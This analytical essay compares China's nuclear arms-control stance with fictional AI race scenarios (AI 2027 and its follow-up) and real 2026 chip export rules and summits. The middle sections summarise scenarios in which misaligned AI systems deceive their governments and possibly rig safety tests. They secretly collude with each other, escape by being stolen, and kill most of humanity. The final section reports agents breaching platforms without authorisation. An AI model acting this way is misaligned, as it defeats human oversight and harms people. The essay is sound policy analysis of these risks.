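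Satellites could monitor a limit on silos without on-site inspections, as they did for the United States and the Soviet Union after 1972, and independent analysts already study the Chinese silo fields in commercial satellite images. Fear of inspection therefore does not explain why China refuses even to discuss such a limit. China's secrecy also extends beyond the location of its missiles to its stock of separated plutonium, which it has not reported to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017. This makes it harder to predict how fast its arsenal could grow.

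### Parity, survival or leverage?

American officials often say that China wants to match the United States. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes Trump's claim in October 2025 that China would be equal in five years. To do that, China would have to add more than 600 warheads a year, roughly as many as it has now. General Anthony Cotton's forecast in March 2025 was more modest: the Chinese stockpile would at least triple by 2035. Tripling would give China about 1,800 warheads, half the present American number.

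Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that China's nuclear expansion will lead to parity. They note that some American officials, when challenged on the numbers, reply that the types of weapon and their readiness matter too. That is reasonable militarily, but it makes the claim of parity harder to test, because China is bound to be close to parity on some measure. The best evidence that China wants parity before it accepts limits is its complaint about unequal arsenals. Equality would remove that complaint, but China has not promised to accept limits once the arsenals are equal.

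China may instead want only a force that can survive an attack and retaliate. The white paper lists better early warning, survivability and the ability to penetrate missile defences among its aims. The number of missiles this requires depends partly on American weapons. The Trump administration plans a missile defence system called Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. A better American defence would give China a reason to build more missiles even if it did not want to match the American total. It would also give China a reason to refuse any ceiling, whatever the ratio between the two arsenals, since a ceiling could stop it from responding. However, almost any build-up can fit this explanation while China's minimum remains undefined.

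A third possibility is that China withholds talks to gain leverage in other disputes. The suspension in 2024 and the embassy's statement in October 2026 are direct evidence of this, since both tied talks to other Chinese interests. But leverage explains the timing of talks better than the refusal of limits, because China declined to negotiate limits before the suspension and still declined after contacts resumed in 2026.

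The wish for a survivable force best fits China's behaviour so far. It accounts for the slow recent growth in warheads, their storage away from missiles, and the kinds of restraint China has accepted. But a government that intended to reach parity in the 2040s might behave in much the same way while it had 620 warheads. China's future choices would show more clearly which explanation is right.

| Future event | If China wants parity first | If it wants only a survivable force | If it is using talks as leverage |
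|---|---|---|---|
| China becomes confident that it can retaliate | Keeps building | Slows or stops building | No clear prediction |
| The United States limits missile defences but keeps its larger arsenal | Still refuses limits | Needs fewer missiles and may stop building | Still asks for concessions elsewhere |
| The United States cuts its arsenal to near China's level | Negotiates limits | May still refuse them | Still asks for concessions elsewhere |
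| The United States stops supplying arms to Taiwan | Still refuses limits | Still refuses limits | Becomes willing to negotiate limits |

Plutonium production could provide an earlier sign. Kristensen and colleagues judge that China has enough material for about 1,000 warheads by around 2030 but would need to produce more to add over 1,000 by 2035. Parity would be very hard to reach without large-scale production, though such production would not prove that China wanted parity.

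On the morning of the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that China had offered to stop building if the United States would "reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons", which he said would be hard for him to do. If the cut came from usable warheads, the United States would keep about 1,700, nearly three times as many as China has now. A sincere offer on those terms would mean that China is willing to accept a limit that leaves it with fewer weapons than the United States. However, Trump was paraphrasing a private exchange, and a government may propose terms because it expects the other side to refuse them. A written Chinese proposal with specific numbers would be much stronger evidence.

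## How do AI scenarios turn a compute gap into negotiations?

China refuses nuclear limits while it has the smaller arsenal, but in the fictional scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), China is behind in AI and repeatedly asks for limits, and the United States, which is ahead, refuses. The scenario follows an American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. Both are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide variety of tasks, and then superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability.

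The story has two endings, and China wants limits in both. In the "race" ending, American leaders keep using an AI system that their researchers suspect is working against them. In the "slowdown" ending, they shut it down.

AI 2027 describes much of its story as guesswork, though it draws on expert interviews, trend extrapolation and tabletop exercises. It expresses more confidence about 2025 and 2026 than about later years, and says progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than it describes. The race ending was written first, as the most plausible outcome, and the slowdown ending was added to show a more hopeful one. The paper recommends neither. The scenario has to specify how far behind China is when China asks for limits and why the United States refuses, but it is invented and so is not evidence of how governments behave.

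### How a shortage of chips becomes a fear of defeat

In the story, by August 2027 American companies have 70% of the world's AI compute, including OpenBrain's 20%, and China has 10%. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. AI systems do most of the research in both countries, speeding up OpenBrain's work by a factor of 25 and DeepCent's by a factor of 10.

A factor of 10 means that a company improves its training methods as much in one week as it would in ten weeks without AI. At the August rates, DeepCent needs two and a half months to match one month of OpenBrain's work. Two months at OpenBrain's pace equals more than four years of research without AI. The balance therefore looks close now but is expected to get much worse for China.

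This reasoning depends on compute limiting the speed of research. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, defends the assumption in a reply to readers who thought the story underestimated China. Researchers need chips to test new ideas as well as to train large models, so adding researchers without adding chips brings diminishing returns. In the group's model, multiplying the number of researchers by 1,000, with each as good as the best human, makes progress only 25 times faster. Having two to four times as much talent as the United States would make little difference for China.

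China stays close as long as it does because it concentrates its resources. The Chinese government devotes almost all its available chips to DeepCent, while American companies compete with one another and divide theirs. As a result, OpenBrain has only twice as much compute as DeepCent, even though the United States has seven times as much as China.

The White House could change the first ratio without buying any chips. Its contingency plan is to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry, to transfer other companies' data centres to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share from 20% to 50%, five times China's. China therefore has to consider the compute its rival could soon assemble, just as America's rivals had to consider its unfinished battleships in 1921.

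The compute gap also depends on when the scenario is set. The AI Futures Project expects China to remain short of advanced chips in 2027 and 2028, because the best ones come from Taiwan and depend on equipment from the United States and its allies. But the group agrees that China would be in a strong position if the rapid progress came in the 2030s instead. The same scenario set five or ten years later might not include a country that is behind and afraid.

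The last step is from research to military power. American officials in the story ask whether a six-month lead would let them disable an opponent through cyberattacks, and whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. This is where the story's China differs most from the real China in nuclear talks. A country with a few hundred warheads that can survive an attack may feel safe with the smaller arsenal, but if AI could disarm it, it could not safely stay behind at any level.

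### What China asks for and how Washington replies

The table follows the American response through both endings, which divide in October 2027.

| Date in the story | Balance | What China wants | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | United States two months ahead | An arms control treaty | Overtures lead nowhere |
| November 2027, race ending | United States three months ahead | A pause, in return for large concessions | The president refuses |
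| December 2027, slowdown ending | Level in capability, United States ahead five to one in compute | A mutual slowdown | The two sides fail to agree |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | United States ahead again | To avoid defeat, with vague threats of war | The president decides to race |
| July 2028, slowdown ending | United States stronger | A peace treaty | The president accepts |
| 2029, race ending | Both sides heavily armed | An end to the arms build-up | The United States accepts |

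In the story, China tries theft before diplomacy. In February 2027 its spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best system, which are the numbers that encode what the model learned in training. China first approaches American diplomats in August, after the United States has tightened its chip controls and caught the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain. Chinese officials also consider another theft and military action against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of American AI chips. Asking for limits is thus one of several responses to falling behind, and China tries it when the others have become harder or more dangerous.

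American diplomats also study a treaty. They note that large data centres are hard to hide and that nuclear agreements offer a starting point. But their government prefers to extend its lead, and Kokotajlo and colleagues give no other reason why the August overtures fail.

In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, may be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China, Russia, India and Israel join them. The committee that oversees OpenBrain must decide whether to stop using Agent-4. Opponents of stopping point out that DeepCent is only two months behind, and they regard a last-minute treaty as extreme and unlikely. The committee votes 6 to 4 to continue in one ending and 6 to 4 to slow down in the other.

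In the race ending, China's leader becomes desperate for a pause. He fears that the United States could use advanced AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese researchers have persuaded him that the AI systems may be dangerous. He offers "unprecedented concessions", which the scenario does not describe. Most of the American public favours talks, but the president agrees with OpenBrain's leaders, who ask him, "Why stop when we are winning?"

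In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a system that is easier to monitor but slower at research, and loses its lead. Meanwhile, the president carries out the plan to merge American compute. By December the two countries have AI of similar ability, but OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent. China expects the United States to pull far ahead, so it wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it cannot get one.

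Diplomats discuss a complete pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Both countries have been working on technical means of enforcement, but neither government trusts them enough, and neither wants to be seen giving in. Both sides are therefore responsible for the failure in December, whereas in November the United States refused. The United States then tightens its export controls again and requires chips to carry devices that report their location.

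Helped by its compute advantage, OpenBrain is using AI to speed up its research 200 times by February 2028, compared with 150 times for DeepCent. American cyberattacks are also slowing the Chinese project by 40%. The president asks OpenBrain's latest system for advice, and it describes three options: holding back, racing for a decisive advantage, or making a deal that gives each side most of what it wants. He chooses to race because he thinks China may not go to war and that, if it does, he can probably make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

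### Why the leader keeps refusing

The two sides fail to agree in December 2027 even though their capabilities are level, which counts against a simple link between parity and agreement, at least within the story. They have very different amounts of compute, and that determines what they expect next. As in the earlier bargaining example, a power that expects to pull ahead has little reason to accept an equal split, and Washington would probably have seen a joint project or a shared pause as that kind of split.

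China's offer in November is harder to explain, because it included large concessions. Suppose again that the rivals compete for influence worth 100 and that each loses 10 by racing. If both expect the United States to win 90, it should accept any deal worth at least 80. China would expect to gain nothing overall from racing, so it should be willing to concede that much, and some agreement ought to be possible.

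The president may have refused because China offered too little, because he doubted it would keep its word, or because he thought victory was certain and would require almost no sacrifice. In that last case, only a surrender would have satisfied him. The question OpenBrain's leaders asked him suggests this last explanation.

A leader's minimum demand can fall a long way while it stays ahead. The figures below are invented. In each case, the leader would still win 90 if the race ended normally.

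| What the leader believes about the race | Value of racing to the leader | Would it accept an equal split? |
|---|---|---|
| It will cost 10 | 80 | No |
| The rival will attack its data centres, raising the cost to 50 | 40 | Yes |
| It will cost 10, and there is a 50% chance that AI escapes control and both sides lose everything | 35 | Yes |

The last row shows the danger the president discounts in November. He has been told that Agent-4 may be misaligned, but he relies on officials and company leaders who think they have fixed the problem. In this ending the AI systems eventually kill almost everyone, so racing was worth far less to the United States than he believed.

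This outcome suits the AI Futures Project's wider argument. The group is most concerned about misalignment and would most like the two countries to stop racing and agree on an international framework. It also argues that an American government determined to compete should enforce its chip controls much more strictly, which would widen the compute gap.

In November of the story, China's leader fears both the United States and AI itself. Either fear could explain his offer, so the offer does not show how much being behind mattered. The slowdown ending separates the two fears slightly. In January 2028, DeepCent suspects that its own system is misaligned but carries on, because slowing down alone would leave it further behind. Fear of AI gives China a reason to want a mutual limit, but being behind makes it unwilling to stop first.

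### What finally changes the answer

The American president accepts a treaty in July 2028, five months after deciding to race. The United States is still ahead, so the loss of its lead cannot be the reason.

At a summit in June, American officials say that China's new system, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if China lets them examine the weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. This is an acute case of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, because the weights are both the evidence that would settle the argument and the asset China most needs to protect.

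The Americans then propose tests that China can run in its own data centres. China uses older AI systems to run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans reply that DeepCent-2 may have rigged the result, since it controls much of the security at those data centres. The two governments have no inspector they both trust.

The two AI systems then settle the matter themselves. DeepCent-2 secretly tells its American counterpart, Safer-4, that it does not care about China. It offers to accept American control of the Earth in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4, which is loyal to the United States, gets most of those resources because its side is stronger. The two systems also draft a public peace treaty that gives both governments almost everything they want. Safer-4 reports the whole bargain to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty.

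Both agreements rely on the same enforcement system. The two AIs design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to uphold the treaty, and new chips that can run only Consensus-1. Each country replaces its old chips in stages, under monitoring. If one side broke the agreement when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight the 30% of its own computing infrastructure already enforcing the treaty, as well as all of its rival's. Neither side needs to find every hidden data centre first, because Consensus-1 would help to expose them.

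Kokotajlo and colleagues give three reasons why the governments accept: the AI systems make a convincing case that the treaty can be verified, the speed of progress is alarming, and the public wants a deal. Alarm and public support cannot be enough by themselves, since in the race ending progress is already frightening and Americans favour talks in November 2027. The clearest new element is enforcement that both governments believe in. But the threat of war and an approaching American election also affect the decision, and the story changes too much at once to show whether enforcement alone would have persuaded the president.

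The treaty does not require the United States, which is ahead, to give up much either, and its limits help the United States win. In 2030 the AI systems help to overthrow the Chinese Communist Party, and a world government under American control follows. China signed because its own adviser had deceived it, an extreme example of the trickery that Maurer listed among the ways two governments seeking advantage might sign the same agreement.

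In the race ending, the 2029 deal also comes from the AI systems. The American and Chinese systems are both misaligned and have already agreed to support each other against humans. They encourage the two militaries to build new weapons, then propose replacing themselves with a joint successor, also called Consensus-1. Political leaders treat the agreement as a diplomatic victory, but its real purpose is to keep the two systems from fighting each other. In 2030 the successor releases the biological weapons that kill most of humanity.

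The story thus solves the commitment problem with a technology that governments do not have. The authors say building a superintelligence bound to a treaty is impossible today. They think it would become easy once researchers could reliably control such a system's goals, although exchanging the chips would still be difficult.

They also describe simpler ways to verify an agreement. Intelligence agencies could look for large training runs, but a country might hide one. Devices attached to each chip could report what it was doing, if both sides helped to design and install them. AI might eventually make lie detectors reliable enough to use on officials, though politicians would have reason to resist. The easiest method is for inspectors to check that chips are switched off, but then the chips can't be used for anything else.

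Under such a shutdown, a lack of compute would slow secret research. A hidden site with 5% of a country's former compute could do research only about 5% as fast, so it would need about 20 months to do what once took one. The authors think this might be tolerable for a short time. Over a longer period, the advantage would go to whichever country was better at smuggling chips and finding its rival's hidden sites. A compute gap that frightens the weaker side could make a temporary pause safer for the stronger side, because the weaker side would have fewer chips to hide.

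### When the side behind can threaten

A follow-up to *AI 2027* keeps the same dates but gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each a month behind it. Agent-4 escapes by letting Chinese hackers steal it. American evaluators then judge that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down. As the United States gives up its most capable system, it seriously considers a joint pause with China for the first time. It lacks the technology to verify a pause, so it begins to fund that technology.

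China briefly takes the lead. By December 2027 the United States is narrowly ahead again, but more than a dozen governments have begun using copies of Agent-4. Many countries are demanding that the Americans stop. An Iranian drone attack hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response.

American leaders are tempted to carry on, but their own AI system advises against it because the misaligned systems behind many of the threats do not fear retaliation as people do. The United States signs a treaty by the end of the month. At first the treaty shuts down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cuts the fast connections between the remaining chips, so nobody can train new models. After a year, a limit on the speed of AI development replaces the ban on training.

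In this version, the side that is behind gets a limit by making the race more dangerous for the leader, as in the second row of the invented table. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 report, makes a version of this argument. When China considers war in their scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues cite the report for the argument that the dynamics of nuclear mutual assured destruction apply to some extent to AGI. If a country that is falling behind can sabotage its rival's project, the leader can no longer count on finishing the race.

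Threats have different effects in the two stories. In *AI 2027*, the president hears vague threats in February 2028, doubts that China will carry them out and expects to have time to negotiate if he is wrong. In the follow-up, an attack has already taken place and a trusted adviser says that more will come. The United States is ahead in both stories when it decides, so the difference is whether its leader believes the threat.

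The follow-up still only weakly supports the idea that a laggard can force a human leader to negotiate. Misaligned AI systems encourage the threats partly to get their own bargain, which gives them three-quarters of the resources in space. As in the original story, the agreement between governments depends on a secret agreement between the AI systems.

### Leverage without a treaty

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is a policy paper with two shorter scenarios. Anthropic develops the Claude models and competes directly with Chinese laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in the restrictions it recommends. Anthropic calls the scenarios hypothetical and says that estimates of the American lead in AI are uncertain, but it is confident that the United States and its allies should stay ahead.

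In the first scenario, American policymakers stop chip smuggling and prevent Chinese companies from using restricted chips in foreign data centres. They also curb what Anthropic calls distillation attacks, in which a laboratory uses fraudulent accounts to collect another company's model outputs and trains its own models on them. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. An American laboratory makes a major advance that year, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

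In the second scenario, policymakers leave those routes open or relax the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains further ground by adopting AI quickly across its economy and armed forces. Anthropic expects such close competition to lead companies to test models less before release and to make governments more reluctant to regulate them.

Anthropic's two scenarios contain less detail than *AI 2027* about who seeks or refuses limits. The United States is ahead in both, but China doesn't ask for a limit in either, and the United States doesn't refuse one. The difference that matters to Anthropic is the size of the lead. It argues that prospects for productive engagement with China are best when the United States is far ahead, and that a commanding lead would give Washington leverage to secure Beijing's cooperation on AI governance. The engagement it supports is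 mainly talking with Chinese experts about safety, which is much less than a pause. It does not describe any limit that the United States would accept on its own models in return.

*AI 2027* and Anthropic largely agree about close competition. In *AI 2027*, the main argument against stopping Agent-4 is that DeepCent is close behind, and Anthropic expects similar pressure if China is a few months behind. But Anthropic thinks a larger US lead would make China more cooperative, while in *AI 2027* it makes the United States less interested in a deal.

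As the American lead grows, China might be willing to concede more while the United States demands more, because a bigger lead improves the leader's terms without widening the range of possible agreements. Judging which effect would be stronger in practice requires evidence from outside these scenarios.

The two works also judge a lead of a few months differently. A three-month lead convinces the fictional president that he is winning, because AI has made research so fast. Anthropic treats a lead of a few months as neck-and-neck competition, although it too expects AI to speed up the development of new models. A lead in months is a poor measure of power unless the author also states how much each side can do in a month.

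### What if nobody can tell who has won?

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026) is more doubtful that a technical lead would bring victory. The report, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, advises American and allied policymakers. It doesn't forecast whether or when AGI will arrive, and calls its method "informed speculation".

The report divides the competition into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one comes to the brink of it, one has it while the other does not, and both have it. In *AI 2027*, China's requests begin around the second phase, when both governments see that the leader is about to gain something the other lacks. On that story's assumptions, the weaker side would most want a limit when the leader had the least reason to accept one.

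CNAS questions several of these assumptions. A country with AGI might fail to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence at a lower cost than other methods. China may not be racing for AGI the way American companies are. CNAS finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but may never become the central goal of Chinese AI. A government that did not regard AGI as decisive would have less reason to panic over a compute gap or offer concessions to close it.

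The phases could also be hard to tell apart, because AGI might arrive gradually or without outsiders noticing. That would make bargaining harder. If American leaders thought they had reached the third phase and Chinese leaders thought both countries were still in the first, their forecasts of the race might differ too much for them to reach a deal. CNAS recommends that the United States develop better ways to track progress towards AGI, which might reduce uncertainty on the American side.

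Its other recommendations combine competition with diplomacy. It recommends that the United States stop its technology from helping China's AI development and open channels with China that cover AGI. It proposes an exercise to examine when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also advises the United States to be ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops AGI first. The fictional China responds the same way when it falls behind in February 2027, six months before its diplomats ask for a treaty. None of the nine recommendations is to seek limits when behind.

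## How far apart are the United States and China in AI, and what have they agreed?

In *AI 2027*, the United States has seven times as much compute as China, but China's best project is only two months behind. The real gap also looks wider in chips than in models. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought China was close enough in AI overall to believe it could catch up, the US government-funded broadcaster VOA reported after the two countries' September summit.

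### Counting chips, compute and models

Chips are the easiest to compare. The most advanced American AI chip that Chinese companies can buy, with a licence, is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product. American export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's peak speed with the length of the numbers it processes. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives approximate TPP scores.

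| Nvidia chip | TPP | Compared with an H200 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 1.0 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 3.4 |

On this measure, a Chinese company needs more than three H200s to match one B300. TPP is only a rough guide, because it relies on manufacturers' claims and gives the H100 and the H200 the same score. It also doesn't measure how many chips each country has. Bessent's estimate is vaguer, because he did not specify whether China was years behind in chip quality or in the number of chips it could make. He was also defending American controls at the time.

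A country's share of the world's compute is harder to estimate, partly because companies can rent chips abroad. Suppose the leader has 70% of the world's compute on its territory and its rival has 10%, but the rival's companies rent another 8% in other countries. The rival's share is then 10% by location but 18% by use. A ban on renting would cut the compute it can use by 44% without changing its share by location. Smuggling makes both shares less certain.

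Analysts often express the gap between models as the number of months since the leader had a system as good as the rival's best one today. The figure depends on which tasks they test, and companies may have better unreleased models. Neither McGuire nor Bessent gave a figure in months. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. For that purpose, the gap in hacking ability matters more than the average gap across all tasks, and the two may differ.

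### Why a wide compute gap can mean a short delay

Two countries can be far apart in compute and close in models because compute grows quickly. In a simple example, a model's ability depends only on the compute used to train it, and both countries' compute grows at the same rate. The rival's delay is then the time the leader took to multiply its compute by the present ratio between them:

delay in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

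The ratios and growth rates in the table are invented.

| What is compared | Compute ratio | Delay if compute grows 4 times a year | Delay if it grows 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole countries | 7 to 1 | 17 months | 10 months |
| Largest projects | 1.75 to 1 | 5 months | 3 months |

In the second row, the leader divides its compute equally among four companies, while the rival gives all of its compute to one. A rival with a seventh of the compute is then only three to five months behind. The delay would be shorter if the rival's developers copied the leader's methods or trained on the outputs of the leader's models.

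But even if both countries had the same model, the leader could run seven times as many copies of it. That matters in areas where running more copies gets more work done, such as research or cyber defence.

In this example, the delay stays constant as long as both countries' compute grows at the same rate. To catch up, the rival has to add compute faster or use it better. American chip rules are meant to stop China from adding compute faster, so they affect the expected future balance as well as the current one.

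### The American rule of 16 November

Until November 2026, American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but did not clearly stop them from renting the same chips abroad. After the United States tightened export controls in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and data centres there could sell computing power to Chinese customers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US government had advised that export rules did not cover such services, because the provider shipped nothing to the user.

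The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security reversed that position on 16 November. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that advanced computing power could help other countries develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

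Exporters now need a licence to supply a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. That is about 758 H200s or 223 B300s. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres that share computing work are counted together. Ten separate data centres could each rent 700 H200s to Chinese companies and stay below the threshold, but linking them to train one model would bring the total to 7,000 and require a licence.

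A data centre that already provides more than this amount has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the exporter must resolve the doubt before selling to it. The rule exempts systems that recommend products in online shops or posts on social media. It also does not cover chips inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent an American data centre.

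The rule also targets smuggling. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter files monthly reports. The Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

The rule gives foreign factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip designed by a Chinese company does not need a licence. This could slow China's effort to replace American chips, while the limit on renting mainly reduces access to existing ones.

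How much compute China will lose is uncertain, because officials will decide on licences case by case and could approve many or almost none. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill in Congress to extend its powers over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. A company challenging the rule could cite that support against the bureau.

American policy on chips is also unsettled. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it. Bessent later played down his differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and said officials were all committed to following Trump's instructions.

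The rule came four days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* describes him as the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China. He was back by 23 November. Trump confirmed that his administration had worked privately for Huang's return, according to the Slovak news agency TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026). Chinese officials forecasting the compute gap therefore have to account for American politics.

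### How China responded

China objected the next day. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries and interfering in its trade with other countries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also called for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

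Neither ministry asked for a limit on AI. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China first seeks an arms control treaty after the United States tightens its chip controls. In November 2026, the actual Chinese government wanted the controls removed. Two public statements within a day of the rule are limited evidence, since Chinese officials may have raised other ideas privately or may raise them once the loss of compute becomes clearer.

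Both ministries also said that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. The American announcement mentioned no such agreement. China may have meant a specific private promise or only a general commitment to stable relations. Either way, it now has a public reason to doubt that future American promises would restrain chip policy.

China's purchases of H200s do not suggest panic about the gap either. Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips. A government desperate for compute would probably encourage its companies to buy every chip they could, even if that delayed the effort. But Chinese companies may have ordered few H200s because they could rent better chips abroad. If their orders rise after the February deadline, the rental explanation will look stronger.

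### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the first two meetings between them produced agreements to set up bodies for trade and investment, prepare tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, and extend the trade truce to 10 January 2027. The governments also agreed to improve communication about the risks of AI.

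Officials discussed AI again before Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported these talks on 21 September, alongside consultations on trade. By the end of the three-day summit, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

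The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including systems much weaker than the superintelligence in *AI 2027*. The White House said Xi had agreed to use the term, but Chinese state media still wrote "artificial intelligence" in their November reports. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China presented the dialogue as a way to develop the technology, whereas the American account of the summit put more emphasis on incidents and risk.

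The incident channel could be useful even without an agreed limit on AI. VOA cites two recent examples of the danger: nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, suggested that one country could tell the other when an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

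For the channel to work, each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other. Triolo added that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A useful warning could reveal what a country's AI can do or which of its systems are vulnerable, which is a mild form of the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in weapons inspections.

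McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the limit of what the relationship could support. On 18 November The Straits Times reported that officials were still expected to hold their first dialogue on AI safety. Neither Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit nor the Chinese one mentions that the dialogue had taken place.

### The understanding on military AI

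Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.

The Chinese account is broader. Global Times (2026), a state newspaper citing the official news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control. The report did not mention military decisions or an agreement about them. Xi's words fit Bessent's description, but Bessent may have presented a general statement of principle as a commitment.

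VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the summit included the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human must do. For example, an officer who takes one minute to approve a hundred targets chosen by AI may not be controlling the decision, despite being involved in it.

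Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He said the Chinese military wanted to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. If deciding faster brings an advantage, each side will have a reason to reduce the human role and will find it hard to tell whether its rival has done so.

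The table places each event in the sequence of asking for talks, agreeing to talk, signing limits and complying with them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Stage | Effect on AI development or compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Beijing summit | Talks | No agreed limit |
| September | Officials discuss AI before the Washington summit | Talks | No agreed limit |
| 26 September | The governments announce an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Agreement to talk | No agreed limit |
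| 16 November | The United States restricts Chinese access to chips | None, because the United States acted alone | Restricts China's compute, not America's |
| 19 November | Shenzhen summit and the reported understanding on military decisions | Talks, with a reported spoken commitment | Would restrict military use only |

The two countries had therefore signed no arms limit on AI. The military understanding could become one, but both countries could still train models as large as they liked on as many chips as they could get. Because it would not affect the American lead, Washington may have found the idea easier to accept. China has likewise accepted restraints on nuclear weapons that do not cap its arsenal.

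Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Reuters, in a report published by AsiaOne, identified tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce as the main unresolved issues.

### What each government says about losing ground

Trump has presented the American lead as something to protect. At the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, he said the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said people had to watch it carefully. Bessent said keeping humans in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". Both men accepted some precautions, but neither offered to slow American development in return for Chinese restraint.

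Chinese officials described the chip rules as an unfair obstacle to China's development and AI safety as a shared responsibility. They did not publicly admit to fearing defeat. Global Times quoted He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, who said the United States should take concrete steps to undo the damage done by its new measures but did not propose that either country slow down.

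Both governments have reason to sound confident in public. If Chinese officials admitted that the chip rule was working, they would encourage the United States to tighten it. American officials would weaken the case for keeping the lead if they admitted to wanting a pause.

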